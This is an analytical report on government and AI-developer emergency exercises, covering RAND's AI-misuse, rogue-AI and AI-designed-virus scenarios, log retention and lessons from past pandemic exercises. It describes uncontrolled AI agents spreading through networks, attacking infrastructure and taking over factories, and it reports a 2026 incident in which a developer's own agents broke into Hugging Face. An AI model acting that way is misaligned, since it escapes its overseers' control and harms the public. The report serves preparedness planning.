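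The rival may also turn a good decision into a bad one. Suppose the cabinet withdraws FlowGPT in the first turn, when 30 criminals and 1,000 hospital security staff are using it. The security staff lose a useful tool, but the trade-off is reasonable because the attacks stop. When the rival appears, the criminals switch to it within hours, while the security staff still have no FlowGPT. Some of them could install the rival too, as Hugging Face did when it used an open-weight model to read its attack logs in July 2026, but a hospital would want to check the software first. The cabinet should now consider restoring FlowGPT, at least for defenders, though this may be awkward after it announced on television that the model was too dangerous to use.

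The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that the rival is equally capable. If it were noticeably weaker, restricting FlowGPT would still deny the criminals some capability. If an equal rival appeared only after six months, the restrictions would have left six months to strengthen the hospitals. Turns in the exercise are minutes apart, so the players can't use that time, though in a real case it might be the most valuable benefit of controlling the developer.

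The open-weight model's developer could still offer some help by taking down the official download and telling defenders how to recognise the model's typical attack code. But the developer may be in a country outside the cabinet's authority, which is a practical reason to have some channel to potential adversaries before the emergency.

### Not knowing who the attacker is

The FlowGPT players knew that criminals were responsible, but RAND did not tell players in its Robot Insurgency scenario who was responsible. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with small changes between runs.

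In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attackers have struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks, and there are reports of similar attacks in other countries. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

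The second turn is about loss of control, not misuse. But in the first turn the players can't rule out that people are using AI to attack, and a misuse emergency may look the same to a government that hasn't yet heard from a developer. In every run the players discussed who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
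|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent that nobody controls | Work with other countries to lock down networks at once | Essential partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. It would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation against an AI agent in the same week.

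Attribution, or finding out who is responsible, is therefore a problem of coordination as well as detection. Two departments or two allies with different theories would push the government toward conflicting responses. Players in the military's 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver faced a milder version of this problem when they struggled to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country.

Suppose that a response aimed at the wrong attacker does twice as much harm as a response aimed at the right one does good. The players acting as the government should then respond only if they are more than two-thirds sure who attacked, since at two-thirds the expected good and harm cancel out. If they are 50% sure and a developer's logs raise this to 80%, they should respond instead of holding back. Waiting for the logs also does harm, so the logs become less valuable with every hour that the developer's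 lawyers spend reading them.

The players also said that if they couldn't rule out further attacks, they would favour a more aggressive response and accept more disruption to prevent another one. A developer that wants to avoid a blanket shutdown therefore has good reason to tell the government early what it has and hasn't blocked. If it waits until it is certain, officials may assume that more attacks are coming.

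**Measures that don't depend on the culprit.** The players looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolate data centres that the attackers may have compromised;
- prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

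The first of these would also have worked in both turns of the FlowGPT exercise, so it best fits the name. The second is riskier than it sounds, because a data centre that hosts the attackers' software may also host an ambulance service's. The players admitted that they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have on society, and asked for these to be analysed before a crisis.

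In all four runs, the players also questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or how to work with the companies that had built them, some of which were abroad. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security uses. European officials ran into the same gap in a different scenario, so it probably wasn't due to either group performing unusually badly.

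The players wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace the origin or owner of the agents, and find out whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Many pointed out that the people who can do this mostly work for private companies, so the government might need a partnership with AI developers. It would also need information from whoever owned the affected networks. In one run, players added that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the government would need another way to reach its partners. A developer's emergency contact list should therefore include a second way to contact each agency.

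A real incident a year later showed why this expertise matters. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company couldn't tell whether they were running on a jailbroken commercial model, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. Hugging Face and OpenAI took days to work out that the agents were OpenAI's own. If the same break-in had hit a power company and killed people, a government would have had to choose its response during those days, when it could reasonably have suspected a foreign state or a criminal gang.

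Later games gave a similar result. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, and the crisis then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond. RAND recommends faster attribution, partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, and clear strategies for escalation.

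RAND deliberately made attribution difficult in the Robot Insurgency scenario, so these games can't show how often it would be difficult in reality. They are better evidence of how that difficulty affects a government's decisions. RAND plans to test this more directly by giving some future players a means of rapid attribution, or ready-made plans to criticise. If players with rapid attribution still can't agree, the government should spend its money on something other than faster attribution.

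### Who was missing from the room

Smith and colleagues list 50 players over the four runs: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks. The list includes no AI companies, so when the players concluded that they needed AI developers' expertise, no developer was there to say what it could offer or how soon.

In the FlowGPT exercises, the players were all officials in the role of cabinet members, and FlowGPT's developer was part of the script. Some of RAND's other games have been for industry leaders, but the published descriptions of the two sets most relevant here list no real developer among the players.

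A fictional developer does whatever the scenario requires. If the cabinet orders it to cut off foreign users, nobody objects that the company can't check nationalities, which was the difficulty with the Fable 5 order. Some of the current officials RAND invited to Robot Insurgency were from the Commerce Department, which issued that order a year later, but the list of players includes nobody from a developer who could have warned them. Companies that rehearse alone have the opposite weakness, because an employee playing a minister is unlikely to threaten the company's leaders with criminal penalties.

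Developers have joined other government exercises, including CISA's first tabletop in 2024. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for half a day on 27 April 2026, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud service. In the scenario, an enemy in the Indo-Pacific used AI to launch cyberattacks that changed faster than people could respond.

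The companies took part in this exercise as suppliers of defences. The Army wanted them to work out how AI tools could defend its networks, and it planned to test some of the resulting capabilities within 30 to 90 days. A developer whose own model is helping the attacker has to decide whether to restrict a product it sells, and nothing in Jamison's account suggests that anyone practised this decision.

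*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises governments to keep running war games about AI-enabled attacks and to widen their access to AI expertise. The organisers of a FlowGPT exercise could usefully combine the two by putting a real developer's response team in a second room with an invented set of logs. The cabinet could phone the team with questions and would have to wait while it found the answers. In the second turn, the organisers would cut the line, and the cabinet would have to continue without it.

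### Which countries have held exercises

Nobody seems to have published a full list of national exercises with AI scenarios. The best count comes from the World Internet Conference, which rated 24 countries on sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. It placed seven in its top two tiers, both of which required a country to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024.

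At least seven of the 24 countries had joined an exercise by the end of August 2026. The true number may be higher, because a country that had joined an exercise but had no agreement or joint publication with foreign partners would fall into the third tier. The assessors don't name the seven.

They also asked about exercises within a single country, as part of a broader measure of emergency response. About 40% of the countries did well on that measure, but some of them may not have held an exercise, since a country with a suitable plan could also qualify by handling a real incident.

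*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a full-day exercise that CIGI held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which members and staff of two US House committees worked through a Taiwan crisis with AI-backed attacks on ports, railways and airports.

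| Country | Exercise | Part played by AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA's two tabletops, 2024 | Took part in the first, including OpenAI and Microsoft |
| United States | Robot Insurgency, four runs in 2025 | None listed among the players |
| United States | The Army's tabletop, April 2026 | OpenAI, Google and others advised on defence |
| United States | The House committees' Taiwan crisis | None named |
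| Canada | The scenarios exercise of spring 2025 | None named |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | FlowGPT, findings published July 2026 | Part of the script |

The table can't be matched to the seven. The Netherlands wasn't among the 24 countries, and an exercise for one country's officials doesn't necessarily count as multinational, even if a foreign institute helped to design it. The Canadian exercise explored possible futures, so it was probably closer to long-term planning than to rehearsing a response. Four of the six rows are for the United States, but this may partly reflect how much American organisations publish.

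A much larger exercise, Cyber Coalition, took place too late for the assessment. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that about 1,800 people from 29 NATO members and five partner countries spent seven days in late 2026 defending digital versions of their own countries against NATO hackers playing the enemy. Ireland's team of more than 90 included health service staff, lawyers and 18 people from its main electricity company. The team had to deal with a ransomware threat to the power system. When attackers got into one of the two virtual Irish grids, the defenders needed 10 or 15 minutes to regain control.

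The newspaper's reporter found it odd that AI played such a small part in Cyber Coalition, so it hardly counts as an AI exercise. But it already has most of what the FlowGPT sessions lacked, including a live opponent, several governments at once and real staff from a power company. The organisers could add a misused model to one of next year's storylines and invite the model's developer to take calls during the exercise.

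## What happened when the emergency was an AI-designed virus

After an outbreak, officials may need weeks to learn that somebody made the virus, and they may never learn whether an AI model helped. RAND put players in this position in Viral Uplift, another scenario in its Day After format. It ran the scenario ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues published the findings in April 2026 as *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

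In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The government could restrict AI models, which might slow the race but can't stop the virus that is already spreading. An accidental release also leaves investigators with less evidence than an attack on a hospital, because there is no ransom note and whoever is responsible has good reason to keep quiet.

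The players' advice depended on how they judged four issues: whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, whether to restrict models or pursue particular actors, where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They still ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability to build. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, and monitoring of the spread of biological weapons. According to a summary of the report on the digest site ThinkTankWeekly, the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI was probably infeasible, and players consistently favoured making society more resilient.

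### What ten days of warning are worth

Early warning probably came first because players could want it whatever they thought about AI. It helps against natural viruses, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Harvard's Belfer Center says public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, and suggests that monitoring wastewater and air could shorten the delay.

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, held a tabletop exercise about a fictional pandemic with the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group uses AI design tools for biology to engineer a virus. The virus has killed 60 million people by the time vaccination begins. Cases rise from 54,712 on 15 July 2026 to 363,333 on 12 August, doubling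 about every ten days. If health officials had noticed the outbreak ten days earlier, they would have started with roughly 27,000 cases instead of 55,000.

Detecting the virus earlier wouldn't necessarily have revealed who was responsible. Scientists in the scenario saw signs of genetic engineering by mid-July, but investigators needed another four weeks to confirm, using evidence from the group's compound, that the group had used AI.

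### The disputes behind the advice

If AI is a force multiplier, a government can mostly spend its money on expanding its existing defences, but it may be using those defences to monitor the wrong people if AI is a game changer, because a group without trained biologists might then manage what used to take a team of them.

Experts outside the exercise disagree about this too. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't get from written instructions. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. By contrast, an article summarised in the Center for Global Security Research's annotated bibliography *Biosecurity 2026* (2026) says that AI lowers some barriers but that the biggest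 ones are in real-world testing and delivery. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, says that AI's biological abilities are advancing very fast but have not yet reached most of the dangerous thresholds.

A developer could help settle the matter in a particular case. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, suggests asking what the AI could and could not help this person do. A developer that still has the logs can use them to answer at least part of that question.

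The article in the bibliography recommends concentrating on a limited number of capable and motivated states rather than on models. That is sensible if there are few dangerous actors, but the race in Viral Uplift also includes non-state groups. Restrictions on a model can stop people unknown to intelligence agencies, unless those people use an open-weight model.

The players in Munich preferred managed access, which combines the two approaches by restricting a tool according to who wants to use it. They rated it moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done properly. Its weak point is that applicants can lie about who they are. The attackers in the scenario had posed as a biotechnology startup to buy their materials and would presumably have applied for access under the same name, so somebody has to check that a customer's laboratory does what the customer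 claims.

Deterrence is harder to apply to a virus than to most weapons. A threat of retaliation can't prevent an accident, and it might not deter the extremists in Munich's scenario, who had apocalyptic aims and expected to survive on a well-stocked compound. A state has more to lose, but the government making the threat must decide what would trigger retaliation. Waiting for a release would be too late to prevent a pandemic, while acting on suspicious requests to a model may punish a country for vaccine research.

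Guerra's report treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker gains less if the victims can contain the outbreak quickly. This argument is attractive because the preparations are useful even if deterrence fails.

The players in Munich gave the least support to controls on the data that developers use to train biological models. They pointed out that vast amounts are already public and worried that controls would slow medical research. They hardly discussed data that is privately held or not yet produced, which is more practical to control. Guerra proposes to produce much more data for curing diseases while limiting the most easily misused datasets to legitimate scientists, a position that is probably closer to the players' than it looks.

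### Other exercises on AI and outbreaks

At least three other recent exercises involved both AI and an outbreak. Georgia Tech ran a half-day workshop for its faculty. NDTV's *WHO Simulates Global Outbreak Response To Boost Readiness For The Next Pandemic* describes a larger exercise held by the World Health Organization (WHO). The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, met near Nairobi for another, according to Mediafax's *Foști lideri mondiali și experți AI simulează deja următoarea pandemie globală*.

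| Exercise | Players | Part played by AI | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | 119 people over ten runs, as the US National Security Council | Generated the virus | Advice to the president |
| NTI and Munich, 2025 | 14 senior leaders and experts | Helped extremists design the virus, then sped up work on treatments and vaccines | Six ways to prevent misuse of biological design tools |
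| Georgia Tech | Faculty, representing governments, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others | Enabled the pathogens | Policy for several crises at once |
| WHO's Polaris II, April 2026 | More than 600 health emergency experts, with 26 countries involved | Helped to plan staffing and analyse data | Activating real emergency structures |
| The Elders, 2026 | Former leaders and other public figures | Detected threats, in a system WHO demonstrated | A government reluctant to report an outbreak |

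In RAND's exercise, the players discussed what to do about an outbreak caused by AI. In the WHO's Polaris II, countries activated their real emergency structures, but the outbreak came from a new bacterium and AI appeared only as a tool for the responders. A developer and a health agency would learn more by activating their real emergency structures for a scenario like RAND's.

The design of the Munich exercise limited what it could show about an emergency response. Its last move jumps ahead a year and turns the players into a commission of inquiry, which rates measures such as managed access, screening and penalties. These measures might prevent the next attack, but they wouldn't help a developer's duty commander in the first week of this one. The 14 players included two people from Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, but nobody from a leading developer of general AI models.

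A developer's planners could borrow a better idea from the Elders' scenario, in which the government of Chad, where the outbreak begins, hesitates to tell the WHO because it fears economic isolation and stigma. A developer that finds a worrying conversation in its logs would have similar reasons to hesitate, and an actor playing the company's head of sales could raise them during the exercise.

### When the logs have gone

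In Ostrand's hospital exercise, the gang was still using the model when the hospital called, so a restriction could interrupt the attack. But a virus might appear months after its maker last used the model, and by then the developer may have deleted the conversation.

Suppose Ostrand deletes its logs after 90 days. A user gets help from its model during the first 15 days of the year, and a virus escapes on day 50. On day 80, health officials report an outbreak with signs of genetic engineering. On day 108, investigators discover that the user had an Ostrand account. By then the oldest surviving log is from day 18, so Ostrand no longer has any of the user's conversations.

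Ostrand could have saved all of them by suspending deletion on day 80, but it had no particular reason to suspect its own model then. To preserve this kind of evidence, it would have to suspend deletion before it had grounds for suspicion. That could conflict with its promise to delete customers' data after 90 days, so its lawyers should settle in advance whether the contracts allow an exception.

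The exception also has to be narrow. If Ostrand suspended deletion for a month after every unusual outbreak, and there were 12 a year, it would never delete anything. A national health agency's report of genetic engineering is a better trigger because it should be rare. In the Munich scenario, this trigger would have saved four weeks of logs that Ostrand might otherwise have lost.

Ostrand can also keep a small part of its logs for longer. If it handles ten million conversations a day and flags one in 10,000 for sensitive biology, it will have 730,000 flagged conversations to keep after two years, less than a tenth of one day's traffic. It should flag conversations for keeping more readily than it blocks them, because an investigator will learn most from the answers the model gave, and those would be lost if Ostrand kept only what it blocked.

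Investigators may not be able to identify the culprit even with complete logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CNN's Deidre McPhillips writes that Anthropic described five cases and found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. The users in the five cases had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, so their account details might also mislead an investigator.

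If Ostrand found 35 new efforts like these every month, it would have 140 to consider after four months. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that its model contributed to the outbreak, and that if it did, exactly one of the 140 was responsible. Each effort would then have, on average, a one-in-1,400 chance of being responsible. Investigators can refine this estimate by comparing dates, places and the content of the conversations, but a flag alone is a very poor reason to give the police a scientist's name.

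The link may also never be proved. The user might have consulted three companies' models, an open-weight model and a textbook, and nobody could tell which of them made the difference. In Munich's scenario the police found a compound full of evidence, but there may be no such site after an accidental release.

### What a developer should rehearse

Anthropic's investigators usually detect concerning activity, study it, identify the people behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page. After an outbreak, a developer would instead have to start with the harm and search for a conversation that may not exist. Developers should practise this separately, because a team that is excellent at banning accounts may never have tried it.

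It also needs to practise acting on weak evidence without overreacting. Panjabi had to do this in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. Panjabi said to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal a possible pandemic. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

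Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, such as an AI-generated sequence of concern reaching a company that makes DNA. But the actions he pairs with them, such as watermarking and better screening, are mostly ways to notice the trigger or prevent the harm. They don't tell a duty commander what to do that night. Nor does the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in October 2026, which, Panjabi writes, largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act. A developer therefore has to write its own list, perhaps like this one:

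| Evidence | What the commander does | What the exercise tests |
|---|---|---|
| A health agency reports signs of genetic engineering | Suspends the deletion of logs | Whether deletion stops within a day, including on cloud companies' machines |
| An outside biologist thinks that a logged conversation may match the outbreak | Calls the health agency and the police | Whether staff know who may receive dangerous material, and how to send it safely |
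| Somebody is still seeking similar help | Bans the account or limits the subject to approved scientists | Whether vaccine researchers keep their access |
| Two months pass without proof | Decides whether to keep the logs and restrictions | Whether anyone has the authority to end the emergency |

The commander needs very little evidence to suspend deletion, because the company can resume it later. Restricting the model requires more evidence, because it could interrupt work on a vaccine. It may still be worthwhile if the user could be planning a second release, or if other groups are trying to copy the first. The commander should be able to say which of these the restriction is meant to prevent, so that nobody thinks it will stop the outbreak.

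Planners can test log retention with almost no disruption. They have a test account hold a harmless conversation containing an invented phrase, wait four months, and ask the duty team to find the conversation. If the company deletes ordinary logs after 90 days, the team should be unable to find it unless monitoring flagged it or somebody suspended deletion. The planners can send an invented outbreak report on day 80 to see whether anybody suspends deletion. The test takes minutes to set up and includes a delay of months, which a two-hour meeting can't reproduce.

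The call to a health agency needs a live test too. A developer's usual government contacts may work on cybersecurity or AI and not know which epidemiologist is on duty. The caller should ask for a named person who can judge the user's conversation with the model, and for a secure way to send it, because the text might help somebody else make a weapon. The agency could then ask a question, such as whether the user had sought help with more than one virus. Logs can't show what the user actually made, so the evaluators should check that the developer's answer separates that from what the user asked for.

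Biologists and engineers may judge the same evidence differently. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) describes two Dutch tabletop exercises on bird flu, with 22 and 19 experts. Biomedical and societal experts first worked in separate teams, which differed on how urgent the outbreak was and what the worst case looked like. When the teams mixed, they found gaps in each other's thinking. A developer could copy this by having its safeguards engineers and an outside epidemiologist write separate assessments before they talk. If the engineers write "no sign of misuse" and the epidemiologist writes "the logs cover only the last 90 days", the commander learns that earlier misuse hasn't been ruled out.

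The planners also need to decide whether to reveal at the end if Ostrand's model helped to make the virus. Players will expect an answer, because after a long exercise they will want to know whether they were right. The planners could instead tell them that investigators never found out, and then ask when they would resume deleting the logs.

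## How far exercises predict or improve a real response

No public record yet compares an exercise for an AI misuse emergency with a real one that followed. Pandemic exercises offer a better test because American and British officials held many of them before Covid-19, and auditors and a public inquiry have since compared those exercises with what happened. The comparison needs to consider separately whether the players found the faults that later mattered, whether anyone fixed them, and whether the players had practised for the wrong crisis.

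### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion about a new strain of bird flu. In the scenario, tourists catch the virus in China and fly home with it, the first American case appears in Chicago, and forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists players from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, who worked from more than 35 operations centres.

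The government's plans put HHS in charge, but the players found that it had no way to assign tasks to other departments or pay them for the work. They weren't sure whether the president could use the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, in a pandemic. HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and the report warned that imports wouldn't make up the shortfall.

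Much of this came true within months. In March 2020, the president declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act and put FEMA in charge. FEMA was not known to have led the response to a public health incident before, according to Horn and Lindsay's *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*. The government therefore had to settle two questions during the emergency that the players had raised seven months earlier. The majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) listed dependence on foreign supply chains among the causes of the poor response.

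HHS had fixed very little by then. Its report is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid-19. HHS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that they were too busy with the pandemic to deal with the findings, and FEMA officials said much the same. In five months, officials could have decided who briefs the White House, though changing the law would probably have taken longer.

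Some of these findings are less impressive as predictions because confusion about roles occurs in nearly every emergency. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) identified 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, the auditors counted 155 problems that affected several departments, and 106 of them concerned coordination or information. The warnings about masks and the Stafford Act deserve more credit because they were specific and could more easily have been wrong.

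The exercises also missed some problems. GAO found that confusing public messages and weak public health services caused trouble during Covid-19, but both had appeared less often in the earlier reports. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported from the audit that HHS had never practised bringing Americans home from abroad, which it had to do early in the pandemic. Players in Crimson Contagion started 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when HHS had already declared an emergency, so they never had to decide whether a handful of cases justified declaring one.

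A proper test of prediction would count both the faults that players wrongly predicted and the faults they missed. Suppose players list 20 faults, a real emergency exposes 40, and 15 are on both lists. Three-quarters of their predictions were right, but they missed 25 of the 40 faults. GAO compared broad categories of problem, so its work doesn't provide these figures for Crimson Contagion. An AI developer could calculate them by having someone outside the response team compare the list of faults from each exercise with the list from the next real incident.

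### Exercise Cygnus and the smaller exercise before it

Britain had more time to fix the weaknesses its exercise found. Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and six prisons. They worked from their usual offices where possible, by phone and email, and ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, an influenza pandemic was in its seventh week, there was no vaccine yet, and the virus could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

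Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff's memories of the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could take them. The planners also admitted a weakness in their own exercise. Players made decisions about mass burials and which patients to treat without considering how the public would react, perhaps partly because they faced no live news coverage.

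The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* says the government set up a board to act on the 22 lessons from Cygnus, with an original deadline of early 2018. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, and 14 of the lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, during the pandemic. Officials had moved staff to planning for a British exit from the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that this planning had helped in the end, because the government could redeploy about 15,000 people it had recruited. But the Inquiry concluded that the work on Cygnus would have been late even without the no-deal planning.

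Preparing for the wrong disease was only part of Britain's problem. Cygnus was about influenza, and because it began in week seven of the imagined outbreak, the players had no chance to stop the virus early. No British exercise had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. But eight months before Cygnus, officials had held a smaller exercise, called Alice, about MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak and listed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of those two.

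According to the Inquiry, nobody in the department or its public health agency considered the Cygnus and Alice exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a pandemic of a new disease. Local government might have asked, but its national association didn't see the Cygnus findings until a court case in 2020 and didn't learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place.

The table follows five faults through both countries' exercises.

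| Fault | Did players find it? | Had anyone repaired it by early 2020? | Had they practised for the right problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS leads but can't direct other departments | Yes, in Crimson Contagion | No | Yes |
| Too few masks and other supplies in the United States | Yes, in Crimson Contagion | No | Yes |
| No practice in bringing Americans home | No | No | No |
| Social care can't absorb hospital patients in Britain | Yes, in Cygnus | No | Yes, although the disease was different |
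| No British plan for large-scale quarantine | Yes, in Alice | No | Partly, since the outbreak in Alice reached only 50 cases |

For four of the five, more exercises would have done little good unless somebody also fixed the problems. The Inquiry reached a similar conclusion about Britain, where officials were so focused on holding exercises and writing reports that the reports "became an end in themselves". It recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and a public action plan within six. It also wants outside experts to challenge the planners, partly so that someone asks what would happen in a different scenario. The UK Government says it has since made significant changes to its crisis structures.

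An AI developer could make the same mistake as the planners of Cygnus by rehearsing only for misuse by its own customers. OpenAI's emergency in July 2026 came from its own agents, so banning accounts would not have helped. But a team that had practised saving logs, pausing a service and phoning a victim could have used all three. After an exercise, planners can cross out the actions on their list that would fail if the attacker had an open-weight model or were the developer's own agent. Actions that would still be useful in both cases are good candidates for the next repair.

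### What researchers have measured

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues describe a common model for judging training on four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. Most research on emergency exercises does not measure the last two.

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. After exercises, participants commonly felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies reported any effect on a real response, and it was unclear whether the benefits to individuals lasted.

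The evidence hasn't improved much since. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Their search for advice on designing exercises found 15 relevant studies, mostly based on participant surveys and the reflections of authors who had often designed the exercise themselves. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* covers 29 papers and is more positive, but also calls for more rigorous evaluation.

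*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports a typical result. It describes exercises in four countries, and in two of them more than 85% of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a health emergency. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise are likely to say this even if it isn't true. In Britain, most of the resulting fixes were still unfinished three years after a well-attended exercise.

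In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, assessors watched four Swiss hospital pharmacies during two exercises at least four months apart. The pharmacies completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. Between the exercises, three pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved its existing one. This is good evidence that teams can improve between exercises, though the study covered only four pharmacies and had no comparison group. Some of the gain may have come from knowing what an exercise is like.

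The most useful study of a real emergency is about the Manchester Arena bombing of 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people and sent 116 to hospital. Two months earlier, health staff in the city had held two exercises on a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise, while in Exercise Socrates staff worked in real time through an attack on the city's airport with 187 simulated casualties. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response to a mass casualty terrorist incident*, later surveyed 86 people, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing, and interviewed 21 of them.

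Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their training higher than other staff did (3.61 against 3.06). The two groups gave almost the same ratings for their own performance and for command and communication in their organisations. The exercises may therefore have improved people's confidence more than their work. But the comparison may hide a real benefit, because staff who had practised guided colleagues who hadn't, and everyone followed the plan that the exercises had tested.

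The interviews make the second explanation more plausible. Ambulance controllers didn't have to call hospitals to ask how many patients each could take, because the plan had already set the numbers. One staff member kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise. Another said easy repairs had let the team concentrate on supplying blood. These changes are better evidence than a rating because they are specific and somebody could check them.

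Twenty-four of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This result favours live practice, although some people had attended both exercises, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most of those surveyed had worked hands-on.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it strong and objective. It rests on what volunteers said about themselves months later, and several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. The study also covers only health staff, and the public inquiry into the bombing found that the fire service took more than two hours to arrive.

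Timing may explain much of the success in Manchester. The exercises were recent, the scenario was close to the real attack, and staff had made some of the fixes within weeks. One person who had set up a control room that night wasn't sure the response would have gone as well six months after the training.

Cost need not prevent a developer from practising that often. The kind of simulation used in Socrates is much cheaper than a full live exercise. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed this kind of simulation in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* and found that it can produce many of the same learning benefits as a live exercise.

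### Why an exercise about AI might mislead

Exercises about AI have further problems, and good replies exist to only some of them.

Players are usually people who accepted an invitation, and their existing views may affect the results. Most of the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games were analysts, and people who agree to play a game about rogue AI may already be worried about it. To check whether this affected the results, organisers need to repeat the game with different kinds of people, such as engineers from a power company or officials who think the danger is exaggerated. If the sceptics run into the same problem, the choice of players probably didn't cause it.

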